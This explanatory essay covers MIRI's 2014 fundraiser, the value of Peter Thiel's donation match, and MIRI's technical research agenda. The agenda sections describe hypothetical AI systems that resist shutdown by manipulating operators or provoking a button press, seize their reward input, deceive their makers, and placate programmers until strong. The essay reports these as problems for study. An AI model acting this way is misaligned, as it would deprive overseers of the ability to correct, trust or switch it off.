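# MIRI's 2014 Winter Fundraiser after the publication of Superintelligence

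## What MIRI asked donors for, and what it raised

In its 2014 Winter Matching Challenge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asked donors for $100,000 and raised it in 17 days. The investor Peter Thiel matched their donations dollar for dollar, which brought the total to a little over $200,000.

### The institute and the book

MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, when it decided to focus on technical research. Its stated mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Its 2014 tax filing, reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists eight employees. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts that year's spending at $947,787, so the winter drive raised roughly a fifth of what MIRI spent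 in a year. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time researcher. In March, Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, announced two more in *One medical expansion of MIRI* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who started in April. They worked on what MIRI then called Friendly AI research and most people now call alignment research, which is technical work on making very capable AI act in human interests.

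*Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out that summer. It is about the dangers of building a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The introduction to MIRI's research agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, draws on Bostrom for its central worry, that a machine could be dangerous without hating people or craving power. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have reason to take resources that people are using. It would also have reason to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to correct it. MIRI hosted a talk by Bostrom in Berkeley and ran an online reading group on the book. The group had been meeting for twelve weeks when the fundraiser opened.

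### The terms and the total

MIRI announced the drive on 1 December 2014 and set a deadline of 10 January 2015. It was a matching challenge, in which a large donor promises to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. MIRI's appeal (2014) set the rate at one for one and the cap at $100,000. Donors reached the cap on 18 December, more than three weeks early. MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014), published that day, reports that the drive raised more than $200,000, including the match.

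Donors could count six months of pledged monthly gifts towards their $100,000 target. The appeal doesn't specify how pledges were counted, but under the rules MIRI had published for the previous winter's drive, all six months counted at once. Employers' matching gifts counted too. Under the same rules, a $2,500 gift matched in full by an employer counted as $5,000. Muehlhauser urged donors whose employers matched gifts to give before the end of the year so that the matching money wouldn't go unused.

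MIRI gave the number of donors as "75+" on the day the drive closed. Muehlhauser thanked "80+" in the *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), dated 1 January, and the undated counter on the appeal page shows 83. A few more gifts most likely came in after the target was met, although 83 is also consistent with "75+". On any of these counts, the mean gift was between $1,200 and $1,350 before Thiel's share, but a handful of large gifts could account for much of that. The counter for the summer drive, in MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014), shows 116 donors and $200,000, or about $1,700 each.

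The target was much lower than the previous year's, when Thiel had offered up to $250,000. Muehlhauser gave two reasons in a footnote. First, Thiel had divided his support differently, pledging $150,000 outright and another $100,000 on condition that other donors matched it. Second, MIRI had done much more of its fundraising before December than it had in 2013. Besides its summer drive, it had taken part in SV Gives, a one-day giving event in May, where it raised about $110,000 from donors and received another $61,000 in prizes and matching funds.

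Comparing the two caps also overstates the drop in what MIRI asked of ordinary donors. In the winter of 2013, Thiel gave three dollars for each dollar from a new donor who gave $5,000 or more. Donors could have needed to give as little as $83,000 to draw $250,000 from Thiel, depending on how many people took up that offer. The 2013 drive also finished three weeks early, as MIRI reported at the time, so the quick finish in 2014 is weak evidence that Bostrom's book had made donors keener to give.

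### The plan behind the appeal

Muehlhauser had explained how MIRI wanted to use its money in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). The top goals for the next six to twelve months were to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more people who could do it, and raise money for both. MIRI planned to do less public outreach and, once a few pending projects were done, less "strategic research", its term for studies of how AI might develop and what to do about it. It meant to leave most of that work to others, chiefly Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute at MIT.

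The reasoning was based on each group's strengths. The university groups had famous advisers and academic standing, and their outreach was working. According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers who had heard the warnings were starting to ask what they and their students could work on, and MIRI was already writing an answer. But MIRI was short of people. Its workshops had produced results and two new hires, but newcomers found it hard to contribute at them without better tutorials and more time with the problems. Muehlhauser therefore planned an overview of the research agenda and a series of tutorials in many cities. He also suggested offering cash prizes for research results and advertising in journals that mathematicians and computer scientists read.

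To pay for all this, MIRI set a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for 2014 and raised about $1.24 million. In MIRI's review of the year, written in spring 2015, Muehlhauser explained that soon after setting the goal, the institute had decided to put recruiting ahead of fundraising. That may be another reason the winter target was modest, although the appeal does not mention it.

### What the money was for

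MIRI listed eight uses for donations in its appeal but didn't say how much any of them would cost, and much of the work was already well advanced. MIRI's later output is therefore good evidence that Muehlhauser had described the institute's work accurately, but it is hard to infer from it what an extra $200,000 bought.

MIRI had promised several papers, including an overview of its technical agenda, and it released three technical reports in December before the drive closed. One of them wrote up a result from a July 2013 workshop. The overview followed on 23 December, five days after donors met the target. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) describes the agenda overview as covering six research topics, with a supporting paper for each. Some of those papers appeared only in 2015. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and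 Fallenstein, 2014) is listed first in the finished packet. MIRI counted 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, compared with 10 in 2013, of which seven were unusually short.

When the appeal went out, a test version of a discussion forum for researchers was already running, with more than a dozen technical discussions. Anyone could read it but only invited members could post, according to the welcome post, *Welcome!*. The post also says the forum would help because some results sat unpublished when their background took too long to explain, and readers who already knew the background could follow a rougher version. MIRI opened the site to the public on 18 March 2015, according to its *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015).

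Three of the uses were ways of finding future staff. Through the MIRIx programme, MIRI funded independent local workshops on its research problems. Muehlhauser said openly in the appeal that the programme's main purpose was to enlarge the pool of people MIRI could plausibly hire. MIRIx had 13 active groups in five countries in December and 14 groups by the spring. By then, about 85 people had attended at least one workshop. MIRI had also hired a participant on contract to look after the programme and was beginning to pay the most productive members for part-time research.

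The appeal named two visiting researchers who were due in January for several weeks, Patrick LaVictoire and Matt Elder. LaVictoire, whose gift had completed the winter 2013 drive, joined the staff in March 2015. MIRI's review covers only the eight visitors of 2014, so it does not show whether Elder came.

The workshops took longer, as the appeal had indicated they would. MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014, to give its researchers time to write up existing results and to recruit. The decision theory workshop it had singled out for donors took place at Cambridge from 13 to 19 May 2015. CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* lists MIRI as a co-organiser and one of the funders, and MIRI (2015) counted at least six talks there on problems from its agenda. A series of summer workshops followed, and the second was just ending when Soares, who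 had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, wrote the message in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*.

MIRI had less to show for its strategic analyses than for any other item in the appeal. It had told donors it was finishing several more, on AI safety and on preparing for disruptive technology. Its list of analyses for 2014, which is roughly chronological, has three short pieces after the last one the appeal had counted as done, all of them replies to public commentary on AI risk. Two large studies were still getting "finishing touches" in the spring of 2015. The delay is hardly surprising, since the mid-2014 plan had called for less of this work.

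The remaining two uses were less directly related to research. One was an edited book of the Sequences, essays on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had posted online between 2006 and 2009. MIRI saw the book as a recruiting tool, because the people who contributed most to its research had usually read the essays. It had meant to release the book in 2014, but a forum post titled *Announcement* gave the release date as 12 March 2015. The book came out as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook of 333 of the essays and some extra pieces. Readers could pay whatever they chose, including nothing.

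The other was SPARC, a free summer camp for mathematically gifted high-school students. MIRI helped pay for it in 2014 and said in the spring that it would do so again in 2015. The camp ran that year, and in *Things SPARC* Chen recalls working there as a counsellor. The students did not study MIRI's research, and most were years away from any job, though Muehlhauser reported that at least one graduate had since shown serious interest in working for MIRI.

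By the spring MIRI had four full-time researchers, up from one at the start of 2014, and about 25 people had confirmed that they were interested in an introductory workshop and available to attend. But Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review that the research programme's growth in 2014 "fell short of my earlier goals", mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. Consistent with this, the review's account of what MIRI did that year omits the tutorials, prizes and journal advertisements in the mid-2014 plan. MIRI grew faster afterwards and reported doubling its core research team in 2015, but it linked that expansion to a larger fundraiser that summer.

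Many of MIRI's supporters came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where their money does the most good, and Muehlhauser acknowledged in a footnote that "some good" would not be enough for them. He wrote that detailed comparisons with other charities were beyond the scope of the announcement, and offered to discuss them by phone with anyone who emailed. The appeal ends by calling the drive a "better than usual opportunity" to help, a phrase close to the "better than usual chance" offered in the winter 2013 appeal.

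## Peter Thiel's match, and whether it doubled donations

In its December 2014 appeal, MIRI invited donors to "double your impact" by giving before the deadline, but most of them probably didn't double it. Peter Thiel may well have meant the match's condition seriously, but donors used up the match so quickly that a typical gift most likely added little more than its own value.

### The two pledges

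Thiel's two pledges to MIRI were the unconditional $150,000 and the $100,000 that depended on other donors' gifts. If D is the total that other donors gave, then MIRI's income from them and from both of Thiel's pledges was

D + min(D, $100,000) + $150,000

where min(D, $100,000) is the smaller of the two sums.

| Other donors give (D) | Thiel's match | Thiel's outright gift | MIRI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
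| $0 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| $150,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |

Each dollar from donors brought MIRI two dollars up to the cap and one dollar above it. The appeal was therefore accurate about gifts below the cap, but only if Thiel would have withheld the $100,000 from MIRI if nobody else had given.

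### What one donor's dollar added

A match is counterfactual if its money would not have gone to the charity, or to one about as good, if the other donors had not given. Let p be the chance that a dollar left unclaimed in Thiel's match would have reached MIRI anyway, perhaps as a later gift. Each dollar donated while the match is below its cap then adds 2 − p dollars to MIRI's funding on average. This is $2 if Thiel would certainly have kept the money, $1 if he would certainly have given it anyway, and $1.50 if the chances were even.

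No known source shows what Thiel would have done, so any value of p is a guess. The two pledges add up to $250,000, the most Thiel had offered in the winter of 2013. This suggests that he had a figure in mind for MIRI and agreed to present part of it as a match. But he could have pledged the whole sum outright, as he did with the first $150,000, and chose not to.

The speed of the drive probably mattered more than Thiel's intentions. Donors reached the cap 23 days before the deadline, so if any one of them had not given, others would very likely have claimed that part of the match in the time left, and Thiel would still have paid the full $100,000. If q is the chance of that happening, a donated dollar adds 1 + (1 − p)(1 − q) dollars, or $1.05 with p at 0.5 and q at 0.9. Neither MIRI nor Thiel published such a calculation, and both formulas are inferences from the terms and dates of the drive.

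Donors in early December could not know that the match would fill, but they had good reason to expect it, since the previous winter's match had also filled three weeks early. The argument applies only to individual donors, because if none of them had given, Thiel would have owed MIRI nothing beyond the first $150,000.

### The case against matching

Three years earlier, the charity evaluator GiveWell had explained why it would not offer donation matches, even though it expected to raise more money with them. *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* says that the large donors GiveWell knew were going to give to its top charities anyway. They would gladly have let GiveWell call their gifts matches, but the match would have been "illusory". GiveWell guessed that most matches are like this.

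GiveWell contrasted them with "influence matching", in which the large donor will withhold the money if others don't give, and uses that threat to influence their giving. Each dollar given then brings in a second dollar. GiveWell still advised donors to ignore such offers, because they can draw people away from better charities and they reward large donors for attaching conditions to gifts they might have made freely. Thiel's match was illusory if p was close to one and influence matching if p was close to zero. GiveWell also described "coordination matching", where a project needs a fixed sum and a funder will pay part of it only if others pay the rest. Thiel's offer doesn't fit this description because it matched any amount up to the cap.

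At least one person had taken the condition seriously in an earlier MIRI drive. Guy Srinivasan, who commented on GiveWell's post, had put up part of the matching money for a Singularity Institute fundraiser and had said that any left over would be spent on partying. GiveWell replied that this sounded like extortion, and that nobody would have a reason to make such threats if enough donors refused to respond to them.

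Jeff Kaufman, who writes about effective giving, showed that a matched gift can add less than its own amount to a charity's budget. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, a foundation wants to fill a $5 million gap in a charity's budget. It offers to match gifts up to $2.5 million but plans to make up any shortfall afterwards. The charity ends up with $5 million whether other donors give nothing or $2 million, so their gifts add nothing. The formula 2 − p never falls below one because it assumes that Thiel was not topping MIRI up to a fixed total.

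Kaufman placed this foundation at the bottom of a spectrum of funders. A funder who gives the same amount whatever others do is slightly better, since each dollar donated adds a dollar. A funder who responds to other gifts, but would otherwise have spent the money on something the donor values about as much, is better again. The charity gets two dollars, but the donor has done only about one dollar's worth of good. A match comes close to doubling the good a donation does only when the funder's alternative was worth much less to the donor.

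Kaufman's rule of thumb was to count a match only if the funder would match gifts to any charity, as some employers do. Thiel's offer did not meet that condition. But a donor who thought MIRI far better than anything else Thiel was likely to fund had some reason to count the match anyway, at least until it became clear that donations would reach the matching limit.

Some matchers do keep the part of their pledge that goes unclaimed. One commenter on Kaufman's post had pledged money for a winter 2014 match at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The drive fell just short of its target, so the commenter planned to pay the same percentage of the pledge as the drive had raised of its target, and thought the rest would probably go into savings.

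Even with a fully conditional match, both sides can claim credit for the same money. Thiel could say that his $100,000 drew $100,000 from other donors and so raised $200,000. The other donors could say the same about their gifts. Together they would be claiming credit for $400,000, twice what the drive raised.

The double counting does harm when people are choosing between charities. Suppose two donors have a dollar each, and a dollar does three units of good at one charity and two at another. Without a match, both give to the better charity and do six units of good. If the weaker charity persuades one of them to offer a match, each donor reasons that a dollar there moves two dollars and so does four units of good, compared with three at the better charity. Both switch, and the total falls to four. The objection is much weaker if the donors would otherwise have spent the money on themselves,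 since a match can then persuade two people to give when neither would have given alone.

### What the experiments found

The best argument for matching is that it gets people to give, whether or not it doubles their donations. A deadline and a visible target create urgency, and donors find a match exciting. A public radio worker who commented on GiveWell's post had seen donations rise whenever the station announced a match. But the worker also said that some listeners wait for a match before they donate, so part of the rise probably came from people who only changed when they gave.

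The strongest evidence available in 2014 was an experiment by the economists Karlan and List. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) reports on letters that a liberal American nonprofit sent to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. A random two-thirds of the donors were told that a fellow member would match their gifts, and the matching money did in fact depend on what they gave. The rest received the same letter without the offer. Within the matching group, the letters also varied the match rate, from one to three dollars for each dollar given, and the cap.

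The match offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money received per letter, excluding the match, from 81 cents to 97 cents, or 19%. The average gift among those who gave hardly changed, so the gain came from more people giving. More generous matches did no better. Letters brought in 94 cents at one for one, $1.03 at two for one and 94 cents at three for one. The size of the cap also made no clear difference. One of the caps tested was $100,000, the same as Thiel's.

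These results are hard to apply to MIRI. Almost all of the gain came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where revenue per letter rose by 55%, so the effect depends on the audience. Karlan and List also excluded people who had previously given more than $1,000, whereas MIRI's mean gift was above $1,200. Among those included, the match worked better on people who had previously given small amounts. If Thiel's offer nevertheless raised other people's giving by 19%, about $16,000 of their $100,000 came in because of it, which would have been useful to MIRI but far less than a doubling.

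In January 2015, just after the drive, the effective altruism writer Ben Kuhn reviewed seven field experiments and reached a similar but very uncertain figure, an increase of around 20%. Kuhn saw little benefit in matching at more than one for one. Most of the studies used impersonal mailings, and Kuhn warned that the effect might differ for matches that spread by word of mouth, as MIRI's presumably did in part.

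Newer work has not changed the estimate much. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers on matches and on rebates, which refund part of a gift. A match steeply raises the total that charities receive, but that total includes the matcher's money, and donors' own gifts rise much less. A one-for-one match halves the price of getting a dollar to the charity, and the average response across the studies implies that donors would give roughly 25% more. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, lowers the figure to about 14%. The results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find no increase, or even a fall.

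A charity can also announce a large gift without using it as a match. Epperson and Reif (2019), in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, reviewed experiments that compared the two approaches and found no clear advantage for matching. In two of the studies, donors offered a one-for-one match gave 24% and 35% less than donors told only about a large gift. MIRI might therefore have raised as much by announcing that Thiel had given $250,000. Kaufman suggested something similar, donating and then challenging others to do the same. Kuhn, in *Results from a survey of people’s views on donation matching*, judged that such challenges work just as well as matches, but wanted field experiments and a larger sample to confirm it.

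### MIRI drops matching

MIRI gave up matching seven months after Thiel's drive. In July 2015, in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, Nate Soares cited the doubts of GiveWell and Kuhn and agreed with their main point, that most of MIRI's large donors would gladly give whether or not other people's gifts matched theirs. Soares did not name Thiel, so his remark doesn't settle what would have happened to the $100,000. But Thiel was one of MIRI's largest donors, so it makes a high value of p more likely.

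Soares's second reason for not offering a match was that matches, though they had worked well for MIRI, drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from what MIRI could do with more money. In the summer drive, MIRI planned to tell donors how different levels of funding would affect its work and let them decide how fast it should grow. The drive raised $631,957 without a match, and Soares (2015) called it MIRI's biggest fundraiser so far.

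Matching returned in December 2017, when three professional poker players offered to match gifts to ten charities. MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017) records that donors reached MIRI's $300,000 cap by 27 December, four days before the drive ended. This took less than two weeks, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). As in 2014, if any one donor had not given, others would probably have given instead.

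### The 2025 match

In December 2025, MIRI announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). By then it had turned from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to wealthy funders, had arranged for the first $1.6 million to be matched one-for-one.

This match was more clearly conditional than Thiel's. MIRI told donors that it would receive the grant only if their gifts matched it, and the grant list in SFF (2025) confirms this for most of the money. SFF had recommended that the investor Jaan Tallinn give MIRI $1,607,000, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge with a deadline of 31 December. The remaining $215,000 was a "speculation grant", which SFF awards before a funding round is complete. SFF also made some speculation grants conditional on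 matching, but it did not specify whether MIRI's was one of them.

The condition was loose, however. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allows gifts to count even if donors promised them before the match existed or gave without knowing about it. Tallinn would have kept any unclaimed money, and he was funding dozens of other groups in the same round, many of them concerned with AI safety. By Kaufman's reasoning, moving Tallinn's money to MIRI would do little for a donor who valued those groups about as highly.

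Donors gave $1,802,437 and claimed the whole match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The total was about $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. Only $514,853 of the donors' money arrived before 25 December, so anyone giving before then had good reason to fear that part of the match would go unclaimed, much more than donors had in 2014. Another $582,427 came in on 31 December alone. MIRI thanked donors for rallying to secure the match, although the end of the American tax year probably explains some of the rush. Donors gave about $195,000 more than was needed to claim the full match, so MIRI could have lost any single gift smaller than that without losing any of Tallinn's money.

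In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal. The donor resembles the foundation in Kaufman's example. If the donor chose the sum to fill the gap, a larger total in December would have meant a smaller gift in January, and the match added less to MIRI's funds than it seemed to at the time. MIRI did not explain how the donor chose the amount. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave another $10 million soon afterwards, about six times the value of the match.

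## The technical agenda MIRI was setting out

MIRI released the promised overview of its technical agenda only after donors had met the target, but they could already read two earlier documents. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a post of 18 October, introduced a paper on "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A reading guide by Nate Soares followed on 6 November. MIRI (2014) warned that the guide was no substitute for the coming overview, and Soares said in the LessWrong version, *MIRI research guide*, that he was surveying MIRI's subfields without arguing for them. Prospective donors could therefore find out what MIRI studied, but could read a full argument for only one of the eventual six topics.

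### Three challenges

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three challenges in building a smarter-than-human system: making it reliably pursue the goals it is given, specifying goals that are beneficial, and getting it to help its makers fix the mistakes its first version will contain. Four of the six topics fall under reliability, because Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions they could already work on there.

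Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing alone could justify trust in a system smarter than its designers. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, had to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That solution would never have appeared in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to find many more unexpected solutions like this, so they wanted a theory of why it would behave well outside the tests.

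### Reasoning reliably

**Realistic world models.** This problem concerns how a machine should learn about a world that contains it. In the standard idealised model, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, a learner receives one bit at a time from an environment and predicts the next. It considers every environment that a computer could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards, and called the ideal agent for this setting AIXI. Both theories place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel. A real machine runs on hardware inside the world, so it should consider only worlds that include it. Nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or rank them by simplicity.

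Hutter's version has a further problem. The agent maximises a reward that arrives as an input, so a capable agent could do very well by seizing control of that input. Punishing it for trying would give it a reason to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to score agents on what happens in the world instead, such as how much diamond there is. But a programmer might define diamond by its arrangement of atoms, while the agent's model describes the world in terms of quantum physics, so this approach would need a way to identify diamond in the model.

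**Decision theory** is the study of which of an agent's available actions is best, given its preferences and a description of its world. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and pick the action with the best result. But a deterministic program will take only one of those actions, so the method needs an account of what would happen if the program took any of the others. Causal decision theory supplies this account by changing the action and holding fixed everything the action cannot physically affect.

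Soares and Fallenstein showed where this goes wrong with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. They gave no payoffs, but the usual pattern looks like this, with the numbers showing what the agent receives:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent and its copy cannot affect each other, so causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed. Defecting then earns 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so an agent that reasons this way defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But two identical programs in identical situations must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get 2 or both defect and get 1. The agent therefore does better by cooperating.

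When the agent cooperates, its copies do too, but it is hard to say what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that does the same thing only 98% of the time. If the 98% holds whatever the agent does, cooperating yields 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 on average and defecting yields 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. But two unrelated programs could also agree 98% of the time because both nearly always defect, and then the agent would gain nothing by switching to cooperation. A decision theory has to distinguish these cases. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made some progress by building programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about it. Some of these programs cooperated reliably without letting others exploit them.

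**Logical uncertainty.** Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty about facts, but it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein described a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Someone who knew the whole mechanism might still be unable to work out which chute the ball would come from. Standard theory can't represent that doubt, because only one answer is consistent with the mechanism. A theory of logical uncertainty would assign sensible probabilities to statements the reasoner hasn't proved or disproved. Those probabilities would need to be consistent with some of the logical links between the statements, though no real reasoner can account for all of them. The theory would also need a starting set of probabilities, and the most attractive candidate had turned out to be impossible for a computer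 even to approximate.

**Vingean reflection** concerns how an agent that improves itself or builds a successor can judge whether something smarter than itself will behave well. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict such minds. The agent cannot check every move in advance, because a successor whose moves it could fully predict wouldn't be smarter. It must therefore trust the successor on general grounds, and a natural argument would be that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound. An agent that reasons in formal logic can't make this argument, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful and consistent system of logic cannot prove its own consistency, and adding an assumption that its own proofs are always right makes it inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practical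 systems would mostly not reason by formal proof, but cited early work in which similar obstacles reappeared when the reasoning was probabilistic.

### Accepting correction

Corrigibility was the topic donors could already read about. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent that tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. Such an agent must not deceive its programmers, it should repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. This is difficult because an agent maximising almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run.

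They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers reward the agent for ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10, the shutdown reward is c, and there is an even chance of a press. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 5 + 0.5c. If it gave up one point's worth of work to talk the programmers out of pressing, and so cut the chance to 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better whenever c is below 7.75. If it spent the same effort on provoking a press, and raised the chance to 90%, it would expect 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c. That beats leaving the button alone whenever c is above 10.25, so an agent with a large enough shutdown reward might do harm on purpose to get itself switched off.

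Setting c at 10 removes both temptations, because the agent no longer cares whether anyone presses the button. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, had developed this idea under the name "utility indifference". But an agent that is indifferent to its button has no reason to keep it working or to build one into its successors. Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements, and they said the problem remained "wide-open".

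They also rejected two easier fixes. Adding penalties for deception would lead the agent to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception did not cover. They compared this to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goals would not be enough either. An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be open to learning whether opiates or stimulants work better but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

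The premise that machines will resist shutdown by default is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent can have several goals, and that respect for human preferences might outweigh the usefulness of staying switched on. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, so we would need further assumptions to show that an agent would resist shutdown when its own actions were leading to catastrophe. This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but it helps a designer less, because the designer would first have to give the machine the right kind of goals.

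### Learning what people value

That task was the last topic, value learning. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its makers would have meant "without doing anything bad", but nobody can write out everything that phrase covers. The machine could also work out what they meant and still not act on it, just as people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and use contraception anyway.

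The researchers suggested having machines learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats. With standard learning methods, however, many different rules can fit the same examples. Given pictures of happy people marked "good" and suffering people marked "bad", a system might conclude that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and manufacture mechanical dolls. It would need to identify ambiguities in its examples and ask about them. Soares and Fallenstein thought inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour, was a good start. Much remained unsolved, including how a machine should model its operators as part of the world and what it should do when they are unsure what is right.

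### Why these topics, and why theory first

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were working on, and that mattered for aligned systems in particular. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community. They also looked for work that people could not safely leave to machines. An AI system with badly chosen goals would still have an incentive to improve its own vision software, but not to correct those goals, and nobody should rely on a system inclined to deceive its makers for research on preventing deception.

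The main argument for starting with theory was an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because in chess, unlike arithmetic, no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by tracing every possible continuation and working backwards from the results. No computer can trace them all, but the method defines what programmers' shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that no one had yet done the same for general intelligence. Soares (2015), in *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, added the example of quantum algorithms, which researchers developed long before anyone could build a large quantum computer.

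One weakness of the plan was that a better theory of reasoning might help people build powerful AI, aligned or not. Soares and Fallenstein admitted this, but argued that the theory would help most with alignment, because developers could probably reach superintelligence with heuristics that nobody understood but were unlikely to align it that way.

When Soares posted the agenda on LessWrong, a forum popular with MIRI's supporters, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed. The reader argued that safety and capabilities would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would teach researchers a great deal. Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable but thought it imprudent to wait for one, and said that Shannon's kind of progress did not require a working machine. Another commenter replied that engineers had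 known the basic physics of bridges and aircraft and still needed experiments to build bigger ones. This commenter also doubted that there was any ideal for heuristics to approximate, since the human mind, the only known general intelligence, was itself a collection of learned heuristics.

Soares granted that practical work was necessary both before and after the theory, but he disagreed about timing. He thought existing systems were too far from general intelligence for safety work on them to have much chance of mattering later, and he expected the solution to take more than "deeper neural networks". This was the weakest part of his reply. MIRI said in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are large neural networks, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Some of them now thought it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.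 The theoretical questions may still need answers, but the practical work Soares put off turned out to be closer to the systems that mattered.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with AI risk among its priorities, carried out the most thorough outside review in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results, all on reliable reasoning. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It compared the submitted work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed strongly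 that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, but declined to give it $1.5 million a year for two years. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and bringing researchers into the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. The grant was therefore not an endorsement of the agenda.

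MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may be true, but it makes the research very hard for an outsider to assess, and most donors in 2014 had far less information than Open Philanthropy did. The review came slightly too early to assess MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, properly. MIRI had not yet written it up, and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. One sceptic later lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next verdict on the research would be no more favourable.

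### What became of the agenda

MIRI won new funding after setting out the agenda, including $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for work on these problems. In 2016 MIRI began a parallel agenda on machine learning, the approach behind most modern AI. To distinguish the two agendas, MIRI renamed the 2014 paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The paper appeared as a book chapter in 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's June 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

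The agenda's main later success was logical induction, a method MIRI published in September 2016 for giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or refuted them. This was the aim of the agenda's work on logical uncertainty. Soares had set MIRI the "very ambitious" goal of producing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about. He called logical induction a promising step towards that goal, with several questions still open.

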